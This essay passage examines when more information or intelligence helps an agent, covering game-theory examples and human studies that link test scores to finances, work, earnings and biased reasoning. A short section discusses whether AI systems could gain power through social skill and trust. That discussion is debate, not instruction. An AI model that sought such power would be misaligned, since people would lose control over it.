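Unlike cells and storms, other people may behave differently when an agent gets better at predicting them. They may copy the agent, refuse to deal with it, or work harder to beat it. Good's theorem on free evidence assumes that nobody reacts to what the agent has learned. When people do react, an agent can end up worse off by learning more, and sometimes by becoming more intelligent.

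### A card game

Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2021), in *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games*, give an example they credit to Bassan and colleagues. A dealer draws a card that is equally likely to be red or black. Ruth guesses its colour aloud, and then Sam guesses. If they name the same colour, each gets $2, whether or not they are right. If they name different colours, whoever is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing.

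If neither has seen the card, Sam should always name the colour that Ruth didn't. He then wins $6 half the time, an average of $3, which is better than a guaranteed $2. Ruth also averages $3.

Now suppose Ruth has seen the card and Sam knows this. If she names the true colour, he copies her, because disagreeing would leave him with nothing, and each gets $2. Lying doesn't help her. If he copies her lie, she still gets $2. If he expected her to lie so often that he disagreed with her, she would do better by telling the truth, and he would then be wrong to disagree.

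| Who has seen the card | Ruth's average | Sam's average |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $3 | $3 |
| Ruth, and Sam knows | $2 | $2 |
| Ruth, but Sam thinks she hasn't | $6 | $0 |
| Sam | $1 | $4 |
| Both, and each knows | $2 | $2 |

Ruth gains $3 from a secret look and loses $1 from a look that Sam knows about. The proof of Good's theorem requires that the agent's old choice still be available and worth as much as before. Ruth can still name a colour at random after seeing the card, but doing so is now worth only $2, because Sam copies her.

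Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, objects that this compares two different games. He argues that both cases belong inside one larger game, and proves that in such a game a player can't do worse when only their own information improves. Suppose chance decides whether Ruth sees the card, and Sam knows only the probability that she does. If it is below one third, he disagrees with her, and she averages $6 when she has seen the card and $3 when she hasn't. If it is above one third, he copies her, and she gets $2 either way. Seeing the card never leaves her worse off. Her winnings fall to $2 because Sam believes she may well have looked, whether or not she has.

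The same reasoning applies to intelligence. Without seeing the card, Ruth has two plans, to say "red" or to say "black". Once she can see it, she can also plan to tell the truth or to lie, so she has four. More information therefore gives a player more strategies. *Ability and knowledge* (Gossner, 2010) proves the converse, that any increase in a player's available strategies is formally equivalent to an increase in information. If Sam knew that Ruth could read the dealer's face, she would have the same problem as if he knew she had seen the card.

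*Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) proves that slightly more information can leave a player worse off in almost any game, unless there are restrictions on how the game may change. The proof doesn't show how often agents meet harmful changes in practice. In zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel find that more information can't hurt the player who receives it. If a poker player gets better at reading her only opponent, he may refuse to play her again. But when they do play, she can't do worse on average, even if he knows she has improved, because she could ignore what she reads and guarantee herself the same result as before.

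An agent outside the game can also profit from what it knows. Kamien, Tauman and Zamir, in *On the value of information in a strategic conflict*, study a "maven" who has information relevant to the players, and ask which outcomes the maven can bring about by passing it on. Suppose a bystander has seen the card. Sam would pay up to $1 to learn what it is, because knowing would raise his average from $3 to $4. Ruth would pay up to $2 to keep him from finding out, so the bystander can earn more by charging Ruth not to tell Sam.

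### News that arrives too early

Information can also hurt people if it arrives before they have made a deal. Suppose Ruth and Sam hold the only two tickets in a draw for £100, and each has a utility equal to the square root of the money they receive. If they agree to share the prize, each gets £50 for certain, a utility of about 7.07. If the organiser announces the result before they can agree, the winner has no reason to share. Before the draw, each then has an even chance of a utility of 10 or 0, an average of 5. A certain £25 would be worth the same to them, so the early announcement costs each the equivalent of £25, although the prize hasn't changed.

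In *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971), the economist Jack Hirshleifer made this argument about whole economies with perfect and costless markets. He asked how much a community should pay an outsider to tell everyone at once which future will occur. The 2009 blog post *social value of homo economicus* quotes his answer, "NONE", and objects that it contradicts common sense and experience.

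Most news is valuable, as common sense suggests, because people can usually do something useful with it. Hirshleifer's answer applies when the news can't change how much there is to share. If an early announcement let Ruth and Sam increase the prize, the prize would have to double to £200 to make up for the lost agreement, since half of √200 is about 7.07. If they had already agreed to share, any increase would be a gain. Einy, Moreno and Shitovitz (2003) find that public information has positive value in some kinds of industry and negative value in others.

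Secret foreknowledge is valuable to the person who has it. If Ruth alone knows who will win the draw, and Sam doesn't suspect this, she refuses to share when she is going to win and offers to share when she is going to lose. Her average utility rises to 8.54, while his falls to 3.54. But if Sam knows that she can predict the draw, he realises that she offers to share only when he is about to win, so he refuses, and both average 5. A person known for forecasting very well may therefore struggle to find anyone who will insure them.

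### Binding oneself

In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling explained how a negotiator can win concessions by being unable to back down. In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer. The buyer signs a contract with a third party to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house, and he shows the contract to the seller. Paying $17,000 would now leave him $2,000 worse off than walking away, so the seller can believe him when he refuses to pay that much. If the seller's best other offer is $15,000, the seller should accept $16,000.

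A buyer too stubborn to reconsider would have the same advantage without a contract, as long as the seller knew how stubborn he was. An intelligent buyer can see this and arrange the contract, so intelligence needn't be a handicap in bargaining.

However, something has to hold the buyer to his commitment, such as a court or an act he can't undo, and a buyer who is good at finding loopholes is hard to hold. Suppose the seller thinks the buyer has a probability *q* of escaping the contract, and would then pay $19,000. Holding out earns the seller $19,000 with probability *q* and $15,000 otherwise, so it is worthwhile if *q* is above 25%. The cleverer the buyer seems, the higher the seller's estimate of *q* is likely to be.

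The timing of the contract also matters, because if the seller has already bound himself not to accept less than $18,000, there is no sale and the two lose the $5,000 they could have divided. The contract also keeps the buyer from adapting when circumstances change. If a rival offers $17,000, the buyer loses a house he would gladly have paid more for.

Committing to ignorance can be even harder. Game Theory 101, a teaching website, points out that ignorance can make cooperative strategies credible and private information can destroy this credibility. Ruth can turn her chair to the wall to show that she hasn't seen the card. But if her advantage comes from reading the dealer's face, she can't easily prove that she isn't using it.

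### Contests for rank

When a goal depends on doing better than others, one agent's improvement can cancel out another's. Suppose two architecture firms compete for a contract worth £100,000. In a standard model from the economist Gordon Tullock, each firm's effective effort is its spending multiplied by its skill, and its chance of winning is its share of the total. Two equally skilled firms each spend £25,000, win half the time and net £25,000 on average.

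If one firm doubles its skill, it wins two thirds of the time, and both firms reduce their spending to about £22,000. Suppose the training to double a firm's skill costs £10,000. The table gives a firm's average net gain, to the nearest £1,000.

| | Rival doesn't train | Rival trains |
|---|---|---|
| Firm doesn't train | £25,000 | £11,000 |
| Firm trains | £34,000 | £15,000 |

Two rival firms can each pay £10,000 for training that doubles their skill. If only one trains, it gains about £19,000 before paying for the training. If both train, neither gains anything, so each ends up £10,000 worse off than if neither had trained. Yet each firm does better by training, whatever its rival does. Measuring the marginal return to intelligence for one agent, with everyone else held fixed, can therefore greatly exaggerate what a whole group would gain.

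Similarly, a chess program that gains 60 Elo points won't win more often if its opponents also gain 60 points.

Improvements cancel out only to the extent that the goal is to outrank others. If training produces better designs, the client benefits even though neither firm wins more often, and a student who studies to come top of the class still learns something. An agent in a contest may also have to keep improving to avoid falling behind, since a firm that does not train when its rival does nets £11,000 instead of £15,000.

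### Trust and authority

Many goals depend on whether other people are willing to help. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that power comes more from the authority and trust that get people to collaborate than from brilliant scheming. He writes that if intelligence means the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of domains, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. He adds that physicists don't run the world, and that Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the US government legitimate.

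The Stalin example is a fair objection to using that definition loosely. It is a weaker objection to Legg and Hutter's formula, which scores an agent across many environments, because Stalin would have controlled the Soviet state in very few of them. Patel's point about where power comes from doesn't depend on the definition.

A leader can keep their authority when someone else has a better plan. Suppose 100 people each earn £10 by following the same leader's plan, and anyone who follows a different plan alone earns nothing. A newcomer has a plan that would earn each of them £12 if they all followed it. Nobody has a reason to switch first, so the newcomer has to persuade them to switch together, and each has to believe that the others will.

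A commenter on a repost of Patel's essay replies that AI systems could learn social skills too. An AI system trained on the right data might combine a great physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people, and thousands of copies might work together. This seems right about the skill, because working out whom people trust and what would persuade them all to move at once takes prediction and planning, which are part of intelligence as Bostrom defines it. But trust also depends on the agent's past conduct and on what others believe about it. If the newcomer is known for talking anyone into anything, the 100 people may ignore even his honest arguments.

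Patel accepts that an AI system could seek power and have the skills to get it, but he claims that training AI systems to be good at valuable tasks such as coding isn't strongly correlated with giving them power. He expects automated firms to outcompete others in ordinary commercial ways, and doesn't expect a single AI system to outthink everyone.

Patel also argues that intelligence does more for groups than for the individuals who have it. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, but Britain grew powerful partly because it had many people like him. Patel cites work by the economist Garett Jones, which finds that a country's average IQ is more closely related to its success than a person's IQ is to their income. Comparisons between countries are weak evidence that higher IQ causes national success, because richer countries also have better schools and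 healthcare, which can raise test scores.

### Cooperation in repeated games

Experiments can test more directly whether intelligent groups cooperate better. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, grouped people by intelligence and had the members of each group play games with one another. All versions of the experiment together had 792 participants, mostly students at the University of Warwick.

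The participants first took a reasoning test called Raven's matrices. Two days later, high and low scorers came to separate sessions, usually without knowing how the researchers had formed the groups. In one version, they played a repeated prisoner's dilemma for 45 minutes with anonymous partners. In each round, both players chose whether to cooperate or defect, and earned points as follows:

| Player's choice | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
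|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 48 | 12 |
| Defect | 50 | 25 |

After each round there was a 75% chance of another with the same partner, so a game lasted four rounds on average. Two players who always cooperate expect 192 points each. If one defects from the start and the other responds by never cooperating again, the defector expects only 50 + 3 × 25 = 125. The defector gains 2 points in the first round but loses an average of 69 over the later rounds.

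High and low scorers cooperated at similar rates in their first five games. The rate then rose to between 80% and 90% among the high scorers and stayed at about 40% among the low scorers.

Proto and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how consistently people carried out their strategies. Someone may know that cooperation is more profitable in the long run but still sometimes take the extra 2 points. Small differences in consistency can have large effects on a pair. If each player makes a mistake in 5% of rounds, the pair has a 66% chance of getting through four rounds without a mistake. If each makes a mistake in 12% of rounds, the chance is only 36%.

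The pattern across games supports this explanation. Intelligence had a strong effect when players had to weigh a gain now against a loss later. In another such game, players could compromise on 48 points each, or one could take 52 and leave the other with 12. More intelligent players reached the compromise more often.

The researchers couldn't assign intelligence at random, so another trait that goes with high scores might explain part of the difference. Greater kindness probably doesn't explain it, because the two groups started out equally cooperative and were about equally likely to say they cooperated because it was right or made them feel nice. The result may not extend beyond students playing simple games for about £20.

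Other sessions mixed high and low scorers. Cooperation rose over time among both, and their earnings converged, so the high scorers don't seem to have exploited the low scorers. Proto and colleagues estimate that a person of any given intelligence earned about 3 points less per round in a low-scoring session than in a mixed one, so how well someone did depended partly on other people's intelligence. Cooperation didn't differ significantly between high-scoring and mixed sessions.

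In most of these sessions, the players didn't know anyone's score. In two early sessions, Proto and colleagues told players their own score and the session's average, and cooperation seemed no different. Learning about a particular partner may matter more. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found that disclosing players' intelligence reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because more intelligent players trusted less able partners less. Disclosure also disrupted a game in which players had to coordinate on one of two outcomes, each preferred by a different player. When each player's payoffs from the two outcomes differed only a little, the more intelligent players tried to force their preferred outcome.

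## Does measured intelligence predict success in people?

Students with high reasoning scores earned more in repeated games when their partners also scored highly. Those games were short and artificial, so psychologists and economists have also compared people's test scores with their financial decisions, forecasts, work and earnings.

Intelligence tests include tasks such as completing patterns, defining words, solving arithmetic problems and remembering lists of digits. People who do well on one kind of task tend to do well on the others, so psychologists combine the results into a single score. The score is usually scaled to an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, which puts about two thirds of people between 85 and 115. It shows where someone ranks among other people, not how much intelligence they have, so a person who scores 140 isn't twice as intelligent as one who scores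 70.

If people with higher scores are more successful, better decisions are only one possible reason:

- **Schooling.** Education can raise both test scores and earnings. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob estimated in 2018 that each extra year of education adds about 1 to 5 IQ points.
- **Family.** Wealthy parents can pay for a good school and later for the deposit on a house.
- **Selection.** Universities and employers choose people partly by tests and exam results. A high score can therefore lead to a well-paid job even if it does nothing for the person's decisions.

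Comparing siblings removes much of the influence of family background. When Charles Murray did this with American data in 2002, siblings with higher intelligence test scores still tended to earn more, so family background can't explain the whole link between scores and income. The comparison doesn't rule out the effects of schooling and selection.

### Costly mistakes with credit

The clearest evidence about decisions comes from cases where one choice is plainly wrong. *Cognitive Abilities and Household Financial Decision Making* (Agarwal and Mazumder, 2010) linked the test scores of people who were in the US military in 1993 to a bank's records from 2000 to 2002. The scores came from two maths tests and two verbal tests that recruits take when they join.

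One group was 480 people who had moved a whole credit card balance to a new card with a low introductory rate. New purchases on that card carried a high rate, and the bank applied customers' payments to the transferred balance first. These customers paid for their purchases in full each month, so they could avoid interest on them by using only the old card. About a third did so from the start, another third worked it out within six months, and slightly more than a third never did.

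People who scored one standard deviation higher were 24 percentage points more likely to find the right strategy. Everyone above the 70th percentile found it, while most people below the 50th did not.

The other mistake cost more. People who wanted to borrow against their home first estimated its value. If the bank's own estimate put the loan in a different price band, the bank could charge a penalty rate. The borrower could refuse at no charge and reapply with a better estimate, but about one borrower in seven took the loan anyway. They paid a rate 2.69 percentage points higher on average, or nearly $4,000 more over the life of a typical loan. Borrowers who scored one standard deviation higher were 11 percentage points less likely to make this mistake.

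Among borrowers who avoided the mistake, test scores made no difference to the interest rate. This suggests that high scorers paid less because they were less likely to make the mistake. If the bank had favoured the kind of people who score highly, those people should have paid less even among borrowers who avoided it.

The link between test scores and these mistakes comes almost entirely from the maths tests. Verbal scores had no effect on the credit card mistake and only a small one on the loan mistake, so these results may reflect a particular skill more than general intelligence. In a separate survey, Agarwal and Mazumder found that people with higher maths scores were also more patient. Patience might itself help someone refuse a bad loan, so the researchers are cautious about claiming that maths skill prevents these mistakes. Their samples of former and serving military personnel are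 also small.

### Consistent choices

Most decisions have no clearly wrong answer, because people want different things. In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013) therefore tested only whether people's choices were consistent with each other. They asked 1,182 Dutch adults to make 25 choices online. Each time, participants divided a budget between two accounts with different prices, knowing that only one account, picked at random, would pay out.

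Suppose points in the red account cost 1 each, points in the blue account cost 2, and a woman with a budget of 100 buys 20 red and 40 blue. She could have had 40 red and 20 blue for 80. When the prices switch, she buys 40 red and 20 blue, although 20 red and 40 blue would now cost 80. Each time she pays extra to avoid the mix she buys at the other prices, so no stable set of preferences explains both choices. Her consistency score is 0.8, because the contradiction disappears if we cut both budgets by a fifth.

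Choi and colleagues then compared these scores with household wealth. Households whose finances were run by someone who scored one standard deviation higher had 15% to 19% more wealth than others with similar income, education and occupation. Adjusting for attitudes to risk, conscientiousness and expected lifespan barely changed this difference. More consistent people were also more likely to own their home, which Dutch tax rules strongly favour.

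However, consistency is not the same as intelligence, since someone who always buys equal amounts of red and blue is perfectly consistent without having to think much. Some participants also took the Cognitive Reflection Test, which has three questions with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The correlation between scores on this test and consistency was only 0.19. Each additional correct answer was associated with about 12% more wealth, but the estimate was uncertain.

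The experiment also can't show which came first. Managing more money may teach people to choose consistently.

### Forecasting world events

Accurate predictions improve decisions, and more intelligent people may forecast better. In 2015 Barbara Mellers and colleagues reported on a tournament in which 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 world events. Forecasters who scored higher on a pattern-completion test were more accurate, with a correlation of about 0.23. Accuracy correlated more strongly with how often people updated their forecasts, at 0.49.

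Frequent updating takes effort as well as skill, so part of the difference between forecasters came from how hard they worked. The organisers also randomly assigned some people to receive training in probability or to work in a team, and both made forecasts more accurate. Because the assignment was random, the effect of this help on accuracy is much better established than the effect of intelligence.

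The forecasters were volunteers who scored above average, which probably made intelligence look less important than it would in a more varied group.

### Range restriction

A correlation shrinks when the people in a study resemble each other. Psychologists call this range restriction, and it is central to a long dispute about intelligence and job performance.

Suppose test scores correlate at 0.50 with performance among all applicants for a job. If the employer hires the top-scoring half, the standard deviation of scores among those hired is 0.60 of that among all applicants, and the correlation falls to 0.33. An extra point on the test still predicts the same gain in performance. But scores vary less among those hired, while luck, health and motivation vary as much as before, so scores account for a smaller share of the differences in workers' performance.

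A researcher who sees only the people hired can correct for this and recover the original 0.50, but the right correction depends on how the employer chose them. Suppose the employer ignored the test and hired the best half by interview. If interview ratings correlate 0.5 with test scores and 0.4 with performance, the test's correlation with performance falls only to 0.43.

| How the employer chose | Correlation among those hired | After correcting as if the employer had used the test |
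|---|---|---|
| By the test | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| By interview | 0.43 | 0.62 |

In the bottom row, the usual correction gives a figure that is too high, and leaving it out gives one that is too low.

### Job performance

For years psychologists cited a correlation of 0.51 between general cognitive ability and job performance, from a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argued that such reviews had overcorrected for the narrower range of scores among people already hired. Reviewers had often taken a correction from studies of applicants and applied it to studies of existing employees, whose employers had probably chosen them in some other way. Sackett and colleagues calculated that the standard deviation of scores among these employees would usually be at least 90% of its value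 among applicants. Their revised estimate was 0.31, which made cognitive tests a weaker predictor of job performance than structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same planned questions.

*A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) combined 153 samples from this century, totaling 40,740 people. The average correlation was 0.16 before correction and 0.22 after.

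The table shows what the three estimates would mean for an employer, assuming scores and performance are normally distributed. The last column uses the earlier formula for picking the best of ten options with imperfect judgement.

| Estimate | Correlation | Chance that the higher scorer of two applicants performs better | Gain from hiring the top scorer of ten, in standard deviations of performance |
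|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and Hunter, 1998 | 0.51 | 67% | 0.79 |
| Sackett and colleagues | 0.31 | 60% | 0.48 |
| Data from this century | 0.22 | 57% | 0.34 |

Several psychologists reject the lower figures. Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, criticised the argument against correcting studies of existing employees for range restriction. Cucina and Hayes, in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, trace that argument to a dispute over studies of the General Aptitude Test Battery, an American test that supplied much of the older data. Others have argued that tests predict performance about equally well in studies of applicants and of employees, which would suggest that range restriction affects both similarly.

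Sackett and his co-authors question that inference in *A reply to commentaries on revisiting the design of selection systems*. In *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*, they favour a correction wherever researchers know enough to make one. Many of the original studies don't report how the employer chose its staff. The dispute continues, and several of the critics co-wrote *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025).

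Sackett and colleagues seem right that a single correction can't suit every study. But making no correction is right only if employers' other selection methods had no effect on the correlation, which is unlikely to be exactly true. So the best figure is probably somewhat above the uncorrected one, though it's hard to say by how much because information about hiring is missing. All the estimates are positive, so the dispute is about how strong the link is.

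Most of these studies measure performance by supervisors' ratings, which reflect what the employer wants, so even a precise figure would not show how well workers reach their own goals. An intelligent employee who does just enough to keep her job and spends her evenings writing a novel may be succeeding by her own standards.

### Income and wealth

*Do you have to be smart to be rich?* (Zagorsky, 2007) used a survey that had followed thousands of Americans since their youth. With various other factors held constant, each extra IQ point was associated with $234 to $616 more income a year, or roughly $3,500 to $9,200 for a 15-point difference. A textbook figure, Macmillan's *Smart and rich?*, gives the correlation between test scores and income as 0.30. At that correlation, the higher scorer of two people picked at random earns more about 60% of the time.

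However, Zagorsky found no statistically distinguishable link between IQ and wealth. He said in Ohio State University's *You don't have to be smart to be rich, study finds* (2007) that being very smart "does not protect you from getting into financial difficulty".

A study can fail to find a link between intelligence and wealth even if one exists. We might expect a link because people with higher incomes can save more, but wealth also depends on inheritance, divorce, illness and how much people choose to spend, all of which make a modest link hard to detect. Holding income constant can also hide a link. If intelligence made people wealthier only by raising their income, a comparison of people with equal incomes would find no effect of intelligence on wealth.

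Income and wealth are also only proxies for success. Someone who leaves a bank to teach may earn half as much but get more of what she wants. Researchers use income because they can measure it and money is useful for many goals. But income understates how much intelligence helps people if more able people are more likely to choose interesting work over well-paid work, and overstates it if they are more likely to care about money.

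### The highest earners

Sociologists have questioned whether cognitive ability still matters in the best-paid jobs. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the wages of 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on compulsory military service tests. The economics blog Marginal Revolution quotes the main results in a 2023 post with the same title. Ability rose with wages overall, but above €60,000 a year it levelled off at about one standard deviation above average. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them.

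Prestige followed a similar but weaker pattern. Linköping University (2023) reports that differences in prestige between accountants, doctors, judges and members of parliament were unrelated to their ability. According to the University of Amsterdam (2023), luck and social background probably play a large part at the top. It adds that the study covered only cognitive skills among men in Sweden, so other abilities might still separate the highest earners from the rest.

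Kording and Marinescu cite this study among their evidence that the returns to intelligence diminish. But the study reports the average ability of people with a given wage, whereas the return to intelligence depends on the average wage of people with a given ability, and these two relationships can be very different.

Suppose a town has 500 more able workers, who usually earn £60,000, and 500 less able ones, who usually earn £40,000. One in 50 of each group inherits a family firm and earns £200,000. Everyone who earns £60,000 is in the more able group, but only half of those who earn £200,000 are. Average ability is therefore lower among the highest earners than among those who earn £60,000, yet the more able workers still earn more on average (£62,800, compared with £43,200 for the less able). The most extreme results mostly reflect luck, as they do when an agent searches too widely and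 a few of its errors are enormous.

The levelling-off is also in dispute. *Notes on the shape of the ability earnings relation* finds that the relationship between ability and earnings becomes steeper near the top, whether the comparison starts from people's earnings or from their ability.

Studies that measure ability and then look at success have generally found that the benefits of higher ability continue even among the most able. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth has followed Americans who scored in roughly the top 1% of their age group at about 13. In 2010 Kimberley Robertson and colleagues reported that within this group, the highest scorers were more likely than the lowest to earn a doctorate, publish scientific papers, hold patents and have a high income. In 2021 Matt Brown, Jonathan Wai and Christopher Chabris analysed data on more than 48,000 people in Britain and the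 United States and found no level of ability above which the benefits stopped.

The gifted children took their tests before their careers began, so success at work can't have raised their scores. But high scores may have brought them better teaching and places at better universities, which could explain some of their advantage. These studies are good evidence that the benefits of intelligence don't level off within the human range, though they don't show how much of the benefit comes from better decisions.

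### Arguing for one's own side

More intelligent people make some errors of judgement almost as often as less intelligent people do. One is myside bias, the tendency to judge evidence and arguments in ways that favour our existing beliefs or the group we belong to.

In a 2013 review, the psychologist Keith Stanovich and his colleagues Richard West and Maggie Toplak described an experiment on bias. Researchers told American students that a certain car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash. About 78% thought the United States should ban the car if it was German, but only about 51% thought Germany should ban it if it was American. Students with higher scores on university entrance tests were about as biased toward their own country as the rest.

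Range restriction might explain part of this, because students at the same university have fairly similar scores. But it probably doesn't explain everything, since Stanovich and West had found clear links between ability and several other kinds of reasoning among students. People who reason better may be no more inclined than others to apply that reasoning to their own side.

The legal scholar Dan Kahan and his colleagues made a stronger claim in 2017, that skill with numbers can make political bias worse. They gave 1,111 American adults a table of results from an invented experiment. In one version, it showed whether a skin cream had helped patients with a rash:

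| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Patients who did not | 107 | 21 |

In the table, 75% of the patients who used the cream got better, compared with 84% of those who didn't. But the largest number, 223, makes the cream look effective. Most participants misread the table, though those with better numerical skills did so less often.

Other participants saw the same numbers presented as results from cities that had or had not banned people from carrying concealed handguns. For some, the numbers showed that crime fell with a ban, and for others that it rose. These participants did better when the correct answer suited their politics. The advantage was about 25 percentage points among people with weak numerical skills and about 45 among those with strong skills. Kahan's explanation is that skilled people calculate the percentages only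 when they dislike the obvious reading, and otherwise accept it.

Later studies have supported Kahan's finding of bias more than his claim that it grows with numerical skill. In 2021 Emil Persson and colleagues repeated the experiment on a large scale, with an analysis plan fixed in advance. They found politically biased answers but no good evidence that the bias grew steadily with skill. Therese Lind and colleagues gave 1,015 Swedish adults a similar table about refugees and crime. People were 18 to 20 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their outlook, but those with better numerical skills were less biased.

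The evidence suggests that people can be good at reasoning and still misread evidence on questions they care about, but it doesn't establish that intelligence increases political bias.

Kahan argues that such misreadings may serve a person's own goals. One person's opinion about guns has almost no effect on the law, but it can affect whether their friends still trust them. If so, an intelligent person may benefit from defending their group's beliefs. This doesn't justify errors that harm the person directly, such as refusing an effective medicine because of its political associations.

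### Differences larger than those between people

These studies support a moderate link between test scores and success. The evidence that better decisions produce part of this link is strongest for credit, where researchers could observe people's mistakes and how much money they lost. For earnings and job performance, nobody has cleanly separated the effect of better decisions from the effects of schooling and selection.

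We can't infer much from this evidence about agents that differ far more than people do. Everyone who takes an intelligence test has a human brain, and almost all have learned a language and been to school, so even humanity as a whole may cover only a narrow range of intelligence. Suppose intelligence has a correlation of 0.30 with success among people. If intelligence varied ten times as much, while each increase in it brought the same gain and other factors, including luck, varied as before, the correlation would be about 0.95. A weak correlation among people is therefore compatible with enormous differences in success between people and much more intelligent agents.

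The evidence from people is equally compatible with small gains from intelligence above the human range, because the calculation assumes that each increase brings the same gain. Studies of people would look the same whether the gains stopped just above the highest human scores or became larger beyond that point, for example because an agent could then solve problems that no person can. Test scores can't settle this, since they only rank people against each other and don't measure how far above the best human score another agent would be.
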